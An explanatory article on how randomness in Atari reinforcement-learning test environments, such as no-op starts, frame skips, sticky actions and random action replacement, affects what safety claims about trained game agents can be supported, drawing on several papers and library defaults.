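# Randomness in agent test environments and what it means for safety verification

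## Episodes, randomness and what a safety claim says

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Researchers usually train and test agents in games and simulators, where a crash harms nobody. Many of these test environments contain randomness, much of it deliberate. Researchers vary the starting position or make the controls slightly unreliable so that an agent cannot succeed by replaying a memorised sequence of moves. The added randomness also determines which runs can happen and how often, so anyone using the test as evidence of safety has to know what randomness was added.

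The most widely used collection of test games is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an interface to an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. In Freeway, one of its games, the player steers a chicken across a highway. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back and immobilises it for a few seconds. An agent for Freeway receives the screen image and returns a joystick move. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick the move, usually a trained neural network. An episode, called a trace in papers on verification, is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one run of the game, from reset to finish.

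A safety property requires that an agent never enter states labelled unsafe. For Freeway, *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) uses the property that the bird avoids the cars, so a state in which a car hits the bird is unsafe. The game's score does not include this property, because points come from crossings and a collision delays the bird without taking points away.

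### The formal setting

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. In the form that Castro (2025) gives in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, it has five parts:

- S, the set of states. In an Atari game, a state is the content of the console's 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers.
- A, the set of actions, at most 18 joystick and button combinations on the Atari.
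- ρ₀, the start distribution: ρ₀(s) is the probability that an episode begins in state s.
- P, the transition probabilities: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R, the reward for taking an action in a state.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. The policy π comes on top: π(a | s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, and a deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action. The probability of a whole episode e is then a product:

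Pr(e) = ρ₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

An episode is possible exactly when every factor in its probability is above zero. A change to the starts, the transitions or the policy can therefore affect which episodes are possible, or only how often the possible ones occur.

Atari games fit this description, except that the agent receives only the screen, an image of 210 by 160 pixels, and not the memory behind it. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. Some games also draw an object only on every other frame. The right model is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the state and action. Developers reduce the problem by giving the network the last four frames at once. Castro found that changing the number of frames has a large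 effect on how well a standard agent plays, which would be hard to explain if a screen were a full state. In the product above, π(a | s) then becomes the probability of an action given recent observations. Two states can look identical to the agent even if one is a step away from a collision, and a deterministic policy will act the same way in both.

Castro complains more broadly that researchers rarely explain how their software maps onto the formalism. By default, two common Atari libraries continue an episode after the player loses a life, while two others end it. A "per episode" failure rate therefore covers different stretches of play depending on the library.

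### One episode, however many runs

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. As Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, an agent in the original ALE always starts from the same state, and in almost all games the same actions lead to the same outcome. If the policy is deterministic too, every factor in the product is either 0 or 1, and exactly one episode is possible. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so 100 runs of it in a deterministic environment give 100 identical trajectories, as Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) note in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

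A thousand identical repeats of a clean run count as only one observation. A thousand independent clean runs would support, at 95% confidence, a failure probability below about 0.3%, but the repeats support no such bound for any setting in which something varies. A single run does determine the failure probability in its own setting, where that probability can only be 0 or 1.

Nagarajan and colleagues avoided the problem by preparing 100 different starting states, each reached by its own sequence of dozens of actions. They also made sure that none of these states put the agent in a bad position. Excluding bad positions is sensible for comparing networks, but it would remove some of the most interesting starting states from a safety test.

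### Three claims about the same agent

"The agent is safe in this game" can mean several things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

A worst-case claim holds that no possible episode is unsafe, however unlikely the episode. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) expresses this as a condition that, from every permitted starting state, the state at every later time step lies outside the unsafe set. Probabilities matter only in whether they are zero. One unsafe episode refutes the claim. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens and which no single concrete run can disprove. Proving a worst-case claim is much harder than refuting one, because the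 proof has to cover every possible episode.

A failure-probability claim holds that the chance of an unsafe episode is below some number p. Corso and colleagues define that chance as

P_fail = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ]

Here x is a sequence of disturbances drawn from a model of the environment, f(x) is the resulting sequence of states, and ψ is the set of state sequences that satisfy the safety property. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the property fails and 0 otherwise, so its average is the failure probability. In a game with finitely many episodes, that probability is the sum of Pr(e) over the unsafe episodes, and claiming that it is exactly zero is equivalent to the worst-case claim. Claiming that it is below one in a billion is weaker, because an unsafe episode may still be possible.

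Most published results on games are average scores. A high average gives no information about whether the agent reaches unsafe states unless the reward penalises them. It may not even show that the agent plays the game as intended. Machado and colleagues, for example, mention agents that maximise their score by circling through a loop of small rewards.

Testers often report only that they looked for failures and found none, which is a weaker claim than any of these. Corso and colleagues accept it as grounds for calling a system safe if the search was adequate. But this result only describes the search. To use it as evidence for a worst-case or failure-probability claim, testers also need an argument about what the search would have caught.

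An invented game shows how much the claims can differ. The agent is a chicken that has to cross a one-lane road. The gap before the next car is long in 98% of episodes and short in 2%, and the agent cannot tell which it faces. One agent, Dash, crosses at once. It scores 100 points if the gap is long, but if the gap is short, the car hits it and it scores 0. Another agent, Wait, lets the car pass first, so it never collides and always scores 80.

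Dash averages 98 points and Wait 80, so Dash ranks higher by score. Dash fails with probability 2%, which satisfies "below 5%" but not "below 1%". The worst-case claim is false for Dash and true for Wait. More training would not help, because Dash is the better policy by average score. The penalty for a collision would have to exceed 900 points before the average favoured Wait. Giacobbe and Kroening suspect that real Atari agents fail for a similar reason, because training maximises expected reward, which may fit badly with a worst-case guarantee.

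### Overstated and understated risk

All three claims depend on the setting. The 2% figure describes Dash on a road where short gaps occur 2% of the time. The setting that ultimately matters is deployment, meaning the starts, transitions and controls under which the agent will actually run, with their probabilities. A test overstates risk if it gives a higher failure probability than the deployment setting does, or if it produces unsafe episodes that could not occur there. It understates risk if it gives a lower failure probability, or if it rules out unsafe episodes that could occur in deployment. Until the deployment setting is specified, nobody can say whether a test overstates or understates risk, or whether a game with random starts is more accurate than one without.

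Take the road described above as the deployment setting. Five ways of testing the two agents then give these failure probabilities:

| Test setting | Dash | Wait | Compared with deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap in 2% of episodes | 2% | 0% | Identical |
| Gap always long | 0% | 0% | Understates the risk of Dash |
| Gap always long, cars in random colours | 0% | 0% | Understates it equally |
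| Short gap in 50% of episodes | 50% | 0% | Overstates the risk of Dash 25-fold |
| Short gap in 2%, and in 10% of all episodes the controls jam and cause a collision | 11.8% | 10% | Overstates the risk of both |

A test in which the gap is always long has too little variation. Random colours add the wrong kind of variation, which is more misleading because a tester could collect thousands of visibly different episodes without one short gap. Making short gaps common overstates Dash's failure probability but still gives the correct worst-case verdicts, that Dash can fail and Wait cannot. Adding jammed controls, which never occur in deployment, distorts the worst-case verdict as well as the failure probability, because Wait now fails in the test.

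Real test environments have gone wrong in similar ways. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in small mazes with objects to collect and objects to avoid, where a perfect episode earned 2.1 points. After training on only ten simple mazes, their best image-processing networks averaged 2.1 on those ten and about −0.1 on new ones. They then retested such overfitted agents on the training mazes with random starting positions, with sticky actions (the environment sometimes repeats the previous action), and with both. Scores stayed high because the noise changed where the agents started and which actions were carried out, but never the layout of the maze. The experiment measured score and not a safety property, but if deployment means new mazes, a safety test that relied on the same noise would also fail to show how agents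 behave in them.

More recently, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Atari games with sticky actions and then tested them on altered versions, most of them easier than the original. The suite includes a version of Freeway in which the cars stand still. Across the variants tested, from 17 games, every type of agent performed worse. Pong shows how this can happen. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to infer the ball's height from that paddle. Noise in the agent's own controls leaves this correlation in place, so it is unlikely to expose the agent's reliance on it. Whether that reliance is a risk again depends on deployment, and it does no harm if the agent will only ever play the original Pong.

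The opposite error is easiest to see in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and one wrong hop can send it over the edge. Machado and colleagues warn that replacing an agent's chosen move with a random one, even rarely, may seriously interfere with play. If the real controls never substitute a random move, the deaths caused by these substitutions would not happen outside the test.

Corso and colleagues want testers to choose probabilities that reflect the real environment, based on expert knowledge or data. This is often hard, and Marzari and colleagues list mismatch between the model and the real environment among the field's open problems.

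### Where the randomness comes from

Researchers deliberately add randomness with a random number generator, whose whole output depends on a number called the seed. A tester can fix the seed to repeat a run, or use many seeds to draw episodes from a known distribution. Nagarajan and colleagues used a separate seed for the sticky actions in their experiments, so that the environment behaved identically from one run to the next despite its randomness.

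Unintended nondeterminism, by contrast, occurs when runs with identical inputs differ in ways the simulator's designers did not intend. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) defines a simulation as deterministic if it always produces the same result given the same history of states and actions. It lists reasons why game engines, on which driving simulators such as CARLA run, often fail to meet this definition. The engine may set the time step of its physics by how long the previous frame took to compute. The operating system may run parallel tasks in a different order from one run to the next. Although often suspected, rounding errors do not cause nondeterminism by themselves, since the same operations in the same order produce the same error every time.

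Nobody chose the distribution of these differences, and it can shift with the machine or its workload. No seed can reproduce a particular run. A common symptom is the flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails although neither the test nor the agent has changed. Chance and colleagues warn that unstable outcomes can create false confidence in the system under test. In their terms, removing the instability makes a simulator precise but not accurate. It can return the same wrong answer every time, and the difference between the simulation and the real world, called the reality gap, remains.

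Randomness can also come from the policy. Many agents are ε-greedy, meaning they take a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action they rate highest. Researchers use this mainly for exploration during training, but Machado and colleagues report that published evaluations often use it too, and that ε-greedy policies tend to score better in the ALE than greedy ones. Unintended differences can also arise in the policy, because many calculations on graphics processors are nondeterministic by default.

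An ε-greedy policy in a noiseless game and a greedy policy in a game that randomly replaces actions produce the same states with the same probabilities. They differ in whether the randomness is deployed with the policy. If developers will ship the greedy policy, a test of the ε-greedy one measures a different agent. The choice of policy greatly affects worst-case claims. With any ε above zero, every action has a nonzero probability at every step, so every sequence of joystick moves is possible. A worst-case safety claim then holds only if no sequence of moves could reach an unsafe state. In Freeway a player can always walk into a car, so the claim is false for every ε-greedy agent, however well trained.

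## How each random element changes the set of possible episodes

Randomness in the environment can enter an episode through the start distribution ρ₀ or the transition probabilities P. If only ρ₀ is random, the environment is deterministic once the agent takes over, whereas randomness in P continues until the episode ends. To isolate these effects, suppose the agent is deterministic and plays an Atari game for five minutes. At 60 frames a second, the episode lasts 18,000 frames. Agents usually choose an action once every four frames, so it contains 4,500 decisions.

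### Random starts

A no-op is an action that applies no control input. For a no-op start, the environment draws a whole number at reset, usually from 0 to 30 with equal probability, and performs that many no-ops before the agent takes over. Each no-op normally lasts one frame, so the longest delay is half a second. Nothing is random after the agent takes over. Each delay leads to one starting state, and a deterministic agent always produces the same episode from that state, so at most 31 episodes are possible.

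Half a second can still make a large difference in some Atari games. Giacobbe and Kroening point out that these games seed their internal random number generators from the player's response time, so a slightly later start can produce a different course of events. In other games the delay changes very little. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, part of the ALE's current documentation, lists eight games that stay frozen until the player presses a button. One is Breakout, in which the player presses fire to serve a ball, then bounces it off a paddle to knock out bricks. The agent sees the same picture after any of the 31 delays, and the episodes differ only if some hidden timer has advanced during the delay and later affects play. An agent that never pressed fire would never lose a ball, so it would pass a safety test without playing.

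Freeway is not among the eight, but Machado and colleagues name it as a game in which initial no-ops have no effect. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the traffic does not react to the chicken, which is safe at the roadside. A delayed start therefore puts the agent in the same position as if it had chosen to wait. If the cars move during the delay, the starting states differ, and "no effect" can only refer to the outcome of play. If the cars don't move, all 31 delays produce the same episode. A tester can check by comparing the console's memory after each delay, and should report the number of distinct starting states along with the number of delays.

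The range of the random starting delay varies between implementations. Castro describes it as 0 to 30. It is 1 to 30 in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, which prepares Atari games for Gymnasium, a library that gives many test environments a common interface. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, from the popular library of learning algorithms Stable-Baselines3, uses the same range. Both exclude the undelayed start. If the deployed agent starts at once, such a test omits the only episode that will occur in deployment. Giacobbe and Kroening's safety analysis used delays of 0 to 29 frames, which also gives 30 starts but includes the undelayed one.

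A human start begins an episode from a state that a person reached while playing. The tester stores several such states, or the joystick commands that lead to them, and the environment picks one at random at each reset. With k stored states, a deterministic agent has at most k possible episodes. Because the states can come from anywhere in the game, Machado and colleagues say this method tests agents in very different situations. They also warn that the selection may reflect the researcher's bias, and that scores from different starts are not comparable. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score the full 21 points.

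Failure rates are hard to compare for the same reason. An agent that takes over near the end has less time to fail, while every agent fails if it starts just before an unavoidable collision. A human start may also put the agent in a position it would never reach through its own play. Such episodes belong in a safety test if a person may hand over control in deployment, but otherwise they can overstate the risk.

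After a random start, the agent has full control for the rest of the episode, so it can still rely on perfect timing. Machado and colleagues mention that agents can exploit bugs in Q*bert with a precisely timed sequence of moves.

### Fixed and random frame skips

With a frame skip of n, the environment holds each chosen action for n frames before it accepts another. A fixed frame skip adds no randomness, so a deterministic agent in a deterministic game still has exactly one possible episode. That episode differs from the one without the skip because the agent has fewer chances to react. With a skip of 4, it can change its action 4,500 times in five minutes instead of 18,000. If a car comes into view just after a decision, the agent can't respond until the four frames are over.

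The frame skip also limits what the agent sees. As Castro explains, the usual software returns one image per decision, which combines the last two frames by keeping the higher value of each pixel. Anything visible only in the first two frames is missing from that image. If a safety monitor reads only the returned images, an agent could enter an unsafe state and leave it again without the test recording a failure, so the monitor has to check every frame.

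With a random frame skip, the environment randomly chooses how long to hold each action. The action still takes effect immediately, and only the time until the agent can next react is uncertain. Machado and colleagues consider both this perfect reaction time and the agent's inability to respond to events during the hold to be drawbacks.

The best-known random frame skip comes from Gym, the OpenAI library that preceded Gymnasium. The Farama Foundation documents its setting as the pair (2, 5), with the upper number excluded from the random draw, so each action lasts 2, 3 or 4 frames. Giacobbe and Kroening instead give 3, 4 or 5 frames, each with probability one third. The documented range is more reliable, and theirs may come from counting the skipped frames in addition to the first.

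The longest hold matters for worst-case claims. If the agent's chosen action at every decision would be safe for four frames, it would also be safe for two or three, so no draw from the documented range could cause a failure. If the range went up to five, this argument would not cover the fifth frame.

### Sticky actions

With sticky actions, the environment makes a random draw on every frame. Let aₜ be the action the agent chooses for frame t and Aₜ the action the environment executes. Then

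Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − σ

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability σ

The ALE sets σ, the stickiness, to 0.25 by default. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this is the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect lag. The default is therefore based on human perception, not on the hardware an agent might later run on.

The environment falls back on the action it last executed, which may be older than the agent's last choice. Machado and colleagues' formula does not make this distinction clear because it uses a lower-case aₜ₋₁, but their text and the ALE documentation refer to the executed action. If the environment fell back on the agent's last choice instead, an agent that chose the same new action for two frames in a row would always have it executed by the second, and no delay could exceed one frame.

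Suppose the agent has been moving up, switches to a no-op and keeps choosing the no-op. The old action runs for exactly k more frames if the first k draws repeat it and the next draw does not. The draws are independent, so

Pr(delay = k) = σᵏ(1 − σ), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

At σ = 0.25, the new action takes effect immediately in 75% of cases, and the average delay, σ/(1 − σ), is a third of a frame. Machado and colleagues print the probability of a k-frame delay as (1 − σ)ᵏσ, which contradicts their definition. At σ = 0.25, the printed formula gives a 25% chance of immediate execution and an average delay of three frames. It matches the definition only at σ = 0.5. Anyone who models the environment for verification should start from the definition.

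A frame skip does not suspend the draws. Within the four frames of a decision, the environment keeps drawing until the new action gets through. After that, the previous and the current action are the same, and further draws change nothing. A change of action therefore has five possible outcomes:

| Frames for which the old action continues | Probability at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 192/256 (75%) |
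| 1 | 48/256 (18.75%) |
| 2 | 12/256 (4.7%) |
| 3 | 3/256 (1.2%) |
| All 4 | 1/256 (0.4%) |

In the last case, the environment never executes the agent's decision. If every decision changes the action, this happens about 18 times in a five-minute episode of 4,500 decisions, and the chance that it never happens is about 2 in 100 million. An agent that seldom changes its action experiences fewer delays, and one that holds the same action throughout experiences none. The same stickiness can therefore test agents more severely if they change actions often.

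These figures assume a separate draw for every frame. Stable-Baselines3 works this way because its sticky-action code sits inside the frame skip. The general-purpose version in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* makes one draw per action it receives. If a tester wraps this version around a game that already skips frames, a single draw decides all four frames. The environment then ignores a quarter of all changes of action, about 1,125 in five minutes instead of 18. A paper could describe either arrangement as "sticky actions with probability 0.25".

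#### The last executed action as part of the state

Sticky actions also change what the state must include. Suppose the console's memory is identical at two moments in Freeway. The chicken stands between two lanes, a car is coming, and the agent chooses a no-op. If the last executed action was also a no-op, the chicken stays still, but if it was a move up, the chicken steps in front of the car with probability 0.25. The game's own state and the chosen action no longer determine the probabilities of what happens next, so the Markov assumption fails unless the state includes the last executed action.

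A verification tool that treats situations as equal whenever the console's memory is equal would merge these two and miscalculate the risk. The agent also does not observe the executed action directly, although it can often infer it from the movement on the screen. This hidden variable affects even the first frame. Stable-Baselines3 sets it to a no-op at reset, so the environment can replace the agent's first action with a no-op. The general-purpose Farama Foundation version leaves it empty at reset, so the first action always goes through.

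#### Why sticky actions are not random delays

A random delay postpones each new action by a random number of frames. Sticky actions can also delay a new action, but they leave the agent more control. Machado and colleagues illustrate the difference with the edge of the pyramid in Q*bert. An agent heading for the edge can switch to a no-op before it lands there. Under sticky actions, the old movement continues only if every draw repeats it, which has a probability of 1 in 256 over four frames and 1 in 65,536 over eight. Each draw is independent, so a correction has a 75% chance of taking effect on the next frame however long the old action has persisted. Under a random delay, the old movement continues until the delay is over, whatever the agent chooses in the meantime, so the player falls if the delay is long enough.

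Sticky actions are therefore a poor substitute for the lag of real equipment. If a robot's motors always respond 50 milliseconds late, every command lags by three frames at 60 frames a second. With a sticky-action probability of 0.25, a change of action is delayed by three frames or more in only one case in 64, so an agent that does well under sticky actions could still crash the robot.

Sticky actions can be too harsh a test for worst-case claims. Giacobbe and Kroening note that they can in theory repeat an action any number of times, whereas a random frame skip has a fixed maximum. In Freeway, a chicken that has begun to move up could keep walking through the traffic regardless of what the agent chooses afterwards. If a car is in its path, the worst-case claim is false. Yet the probability that an unwanted action lasts 60 frames, or one second, is about 10⁻³⁶, so this possibility has no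 noticeable effect on the failure probability. A tester who wants a useful worst-case result could limit consecutive repeats and make the claim for that modified environment.

### Random action replacement

Under uniformly random replacement, the environment sometimes discards the agent's action and executes one drawn uniformly from all legal actions. It usually makes this draw once per decision. The game's response to the executed action stays deterministic. Sticky actions can only repeat an action the agent chose earlier, apart from a possible no-op at the start, but random replacement can introduce any legal action at any time. Every sequence of legal actions is therefore possible, as it is under an ε-greedy policy, and the consequence for worst-case claims is the same.

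Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark of Atari games with added uncertainty, confuse the two methods. They give this formula for sticky actions:

C(ã | a) = (1 − α) · 1{ã = a} + α · u(ã)

Here a is the chosen action, ã is the executed action, α is the probability of interference and u(ã) is the chance of drawing ã at random. The last executed action does not appear, so the formula describes random replacement. That is also what their software does. With b for the last executed action, the formula for sticky actions would be

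C(ã | a, b) = (1 − σ) · 1{ã = a} + σ · 1{ã = b}

Their results for this kind of noise therefore concern random replacement, mostly at α = 0.3, and provide no evidence about sticky actions.

The random draw can also return the action the agent chose. At α = 0.3, the action therefore changes in 22.5% of decisions in Breakout, which has four actions, and in 28.3% in Boxing, which has 18. Machado and colleagues instead define the replacement as a different action, so the probability of interference equals the rate of actual changes.

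The set of replacement actions can matter more than the replacement rate. In Bank Heist, pressing the fire button drops a bomb, and a badly timed press can kill the player instantly. To reduce such deaths, Barsainyan and colleagues drew replacements for this game only from the first ten actions in the ALE's list. Nine of the full 18 actions press fire, but only one of the first ten does. A random replacement can still drop a bomb, but it is five times less likely to. A safety test with the restricted list would therefore give a lower failure probability for the same agent at the same α.

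### Random events inside the game

Much of what looks random in a game follows from its earlier states and inputs. In Atari games, according to Giacobbe and Kroening, only the initialisation depends on an outside seed. The emulator fills the console's memory with values from a random number generator, which it seeds from the system clock. If the tester does not fix this seed, the clock can be another source of random starts. Once play begins, the game's internal random number generator is part of its state, so every transition has probability 0 or 1.

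*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the player's inputs influence the random number generator in Pokémon Red, a role-playing game released for the Game Boy in 1996. Although wild creatures seem to appear at random and attacks seem to do double damage at random, a player who presses the same buttons at the same times gets the same encounters and the same damage. People who try to finish the game as fast as possible routinely exploit this. A trained agent could too, for instance by using an exact sequence of inputs to meet a strong creature and catch it at the first attempt.

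For a deterministic agent, then, a battle that looks random has only one possible outcome. If the safety property is that the whole team never faints, a run without a failure may be due to good play or a lucky sequence of inputs, and repeating the run cannot show which. Comparing two agents on one run each has the same weakness, because a single different button press early on can change the chance outcomes that follow. Pleines and colleagues suggest a sequence of random button presses after each reset. Their agent uses seven buttons, so five random presses give up to 16,807 different openings. This works like a no-op start with more variety, and the game remains deterministic after the last random press.

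Testers can also add events that are random in the strict sense. If ξ is the event and F(ξ) its probability, the transition probabilities become an average over the events:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ F(ξ) · P(s′ | s, a, ξ), summed over all ξ

In a modified version of Breakout in *STORI*, a ball that hits a brick has a 25% chance of bouncing off without destroying it. In Boxing, the two fighters swap colours at random six or seven times in a two-minute round. The agent cannot prevent these random events, although it may be able to avoid the situations in which they matter. A hit on a brick has only two possible outcomes, but a random position on a continuous scale would in theory have infinitely many, which could make them impossible to list.

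Barsainyan and colleagues sort uncertainty into the types below. The last column shows whether each type adds possible episodes for a deterministic agent in an otherwise deterministic game.

| Type | What changes | Example | Adds possible episodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, and the agent reads the game's memory | Breakout with labelled memory values | No |
| 1 | The executed action | A random action with probability 0.3 | Yes |
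| 2.1 | Events outside the agent's control | The robber in Bank Heist jumps to another city with probability 0.001 | Yes |
| 2.2 | The rules, as time passes (concept drift) | After 300 steps of Breakout, the ball becomes invisible on most of its path | Only if the timing or the new rules are random |
| 3.1 | The form of the observation | The agent sees the screen instead of the memory | No |
| 3.2 | The information in the observation | The opponent in Boxing is invisible for 70% of the episode, at random | Only if the hiding is random |

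Permanently hiding the score or changing the rules at a fixed time may make a game much harder. The agent receives different observations, so it may act differently and reach unsafe states that it used to avoid, but there is still only one possible episode. Hiding information at random adds possible episodes, even though it doesn't change the game's mechanics, because the agent's choices depend on what it happens to see.

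### Counting the possible episodes

The number of possible episodes determines whether a tester could run all of them. For a deterministic agent that makes up to 4,500 decisions, in a game with no other randomness, the upper bounds are:

| Random element | When the environment draws | Outcomes | Upper bound on episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op start, 0 to 30 | Once, at reset | 31 | 31 |
| Human start | Once, at reset | k stored states | k |
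| Random frame skip with three values | At every decision | 3 per decision | 3⁴⁵⁰⁰, about 10²¹⁴⁷ |
| Sticky actions with a frame skip of 4 | On every frame | 5 per decision | 5⁴⁵⁰⁰, about 10³¹⁴⁵ |
| Random replacement, 18 actions | At every decision | 18 per decision | 18⁴⁵⁰⁰, about 10⁵⁶⁴⁹ |

A tester can run all 31 no-op starts in an afternoon, but nobody could run the 10²¹⁴⁷ episodes that are possible when each of 4,500 decisions is held for 2, 3 or 4 frames. Those 4,500 decisions last three and three-quarter minutes on average. Five minutes would contain about 6,000 decisions and allow even more episodes.

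The real numbers are smaller. Some episodes end early because the player runs out of lives. Sticky actions have five outcomes only when the agent changes its action, and one when the agent repeats it. Different draws can also have the same effect. In Freeway, for example, the action the environment executes makes no difference while a collision keeps the chicken immobilised.

The console's 128 bytes of memory can hold only 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) different contents, so 10²¹⁴⁷ episodes would also have to pass through many of the same states. A program that checks each distinct state once, counting the recent images and any stored action as part of the state, can therefore do far less work than one that runs every episode. The reduction depends on how many of those states the agent can reach.

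The mathematical description of an environment can also allow more episodes than the software can produce. If a program reseeds its random number generator with a 32-bit number for each episode, a deterministic agent has at most about 4.3 billion possible episodes, one for each seed. An unsafe episode that the description allows may not correspond to any of those seeds. A worst-case claim about the described environment is therefore stronger than one about a particular program, and testers should specify which they mean.

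The bounds do not measure how much risk an element adds. Under sticky actions at 0.25, if an agent changes its action at every decision, its most likely episode is the one without any delay, and even that has a probability of only about 10⁻⁵⁶². The other episodes could all be safe, or a large share of them could end in the same collision. A no-op start with 31 episodes may include a failure that sticky actions almost never produce.

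### What the libraries do by default

A tester who accepts the default settings may get any of these elements or none. The ALE's current standard version, "v5", uses sticky actions and a fixed frame skip. The older "v0" combined sticky actions with a random skip, and "v4" had only the random skip. According to the Farama Foundation, recent releases of the ALE register just two versions of each game, "v5" and "NoFrameskip-v4", which adds no randomness. Users can still recreate the other versions by entering their settings manually.

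The ALE also includes a faster interface that runs many games in parallel. Its defaults, as listed in the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, switch sticky actions off and no-op starts on. The same game from the same software project can therefore have a very different set of possible episodes:

| Software and default settings | Sticky probability | Frame skip | No-op start | Possible episodes for a deterministic agent |
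|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE "v5" | 0.25 | 4 | None | Up to 5 outcomes per decision |
| ALE "NoFrameskip-v4" | 0 | 1 (no skip) | None | 1 |
| Older "v0" | 0.25 | 2, 3 or 4 | None | Several outcomes per decision |
| Older "v4" | 0 | 2, 3 or 4 | None | Up to 3 outcomes per decision |
| ALE vector environment | 0 | 4 | Up to 30 | At most 31 |
| Gymnasium's Atari preprocessing | Taken from the game it wraps | 4 | 1 to 30 | At most 30 if the game is not sticky |
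| Stable-Baselines3 | 0 | 4 | 1 to 30 | At most 30 |

The last column assumes a fixed emulator seed. Sticky actions are also off by default (probability 0) in EnvPool, which runs many environments at high speed, and in OpenEnv's Atari games, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.

Gymnasium's preprocessing is the easiest of these to misread. It handles the frame skip itself and requires the tester to turn off the skip in the underlying game, but it leaves the game's sticky-action setting unchanged. A "v5" game therefore keeps its 25% chance of sticky actions and also gets a random start of up to 30 no-ops. With a "NoFrameskip-v4" game, the random start is the only random element. A test report that mentions "Gymnasium with standard Atari preprocessing" could thus refer to 30 possible episodes or to more than anyone could run.

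## Experiments that add randomness to games

Researchers began adding randomness to Atari games because some agents scored well by replaying memorised moves. Their experiments show how much the randomness setting can change a result. Some researchers trained a separate agent under each setting, which shows how well a training method copes with it. Others changed the setting after training, which shows how a finished agent, the usual subject of a safety test, copes with randomness that was absent from its training.

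### Memorised play and the Brute

Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to find out how far memorisation alone could go in the original, deterministic ALE. The Brute uses the screen only to tell one history from another. A history is the full sequence of actions, screens and rewards since the last reset, and the Brute treats each history as a separate state. It learns as follows:

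1. It plays an episode and adds every history along the way to a tree. The root is the empty history at reset. Each branch is an action together with the screen and reward that followed.
2. When the episode ends, it works backwards from the last move to the root and updates the value of each action on that path. The value is the reward for the action plus the value of the best known action afterwards.
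3. In the next episode, it follows the branches with the highest values, which replays the best sequence found so far. Where the tree ends, it has no values to compare and picks moves at random.
4. Now and then it takes a random action inside the tree as well, in case that leads to a better sequence. It does this less often at histories it has visited many times.

The update in step 2 is

q(h, a) = Σ p(h′ | h, a) · [ r + max q(h′, b) ], summed over all h′

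Here h is the history, a the action, h′ the history that follows, r the reward, and p(h′ | h, a) the share of past attempts in which h′ followed. The maximum is over the next actions b. In a deterministic game, one attempt is enough to learn what follows, so q(h, a) is the highest total reward the Brute has collected after taking a at h. The Brute can always repeat the actions that earned this reward, though a better continuation may exist.

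Sticky actions break this guarantee. At a stickiness of 0.25, the chance that ten changes of action in a row all take effect immediately is 5.6%, and for 20 it is 0.3%. If each delay alters the screen, the Brute soon reaches a history outside its tree and plays at random from there. Its values also become too optimistic. If it has tried an action only once and got a lucky outcome, p is 1 for that outcome, so the formula assumes the action will always produce it.

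Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two ordinary learning methods. DQN (deep Q-network) is a neural network that estimates the value of each action from recent frames. The other method, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, is linear, meaning that it adds up weights for hand-designed features of the image. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, after 50 million frames:

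| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | Linear, no noise | Linear, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

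Without noise, the Brute had the best score in Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier evaluation that Machado and colleagues cite, it beat the best learning method in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's fell 11% in Asterix and rose 2% in Space Invaders.

Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. This slightly understates the effect on the linear method, whose scores fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. With 24 training runs per setting, differences of that size are unlikely to be chance. The experiment can't show whether the linear method relied partly on determinism or the noise simply made these games harder.

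Machado and colleagues trained every agent under the setting in which they scored it, so their experiment doesn't test how an agent trained without noise would handle sticky actions. The Brute failed even though it had 50 million frames to adapt to sticky actions. DQN's small losses show only that it can learn with them.

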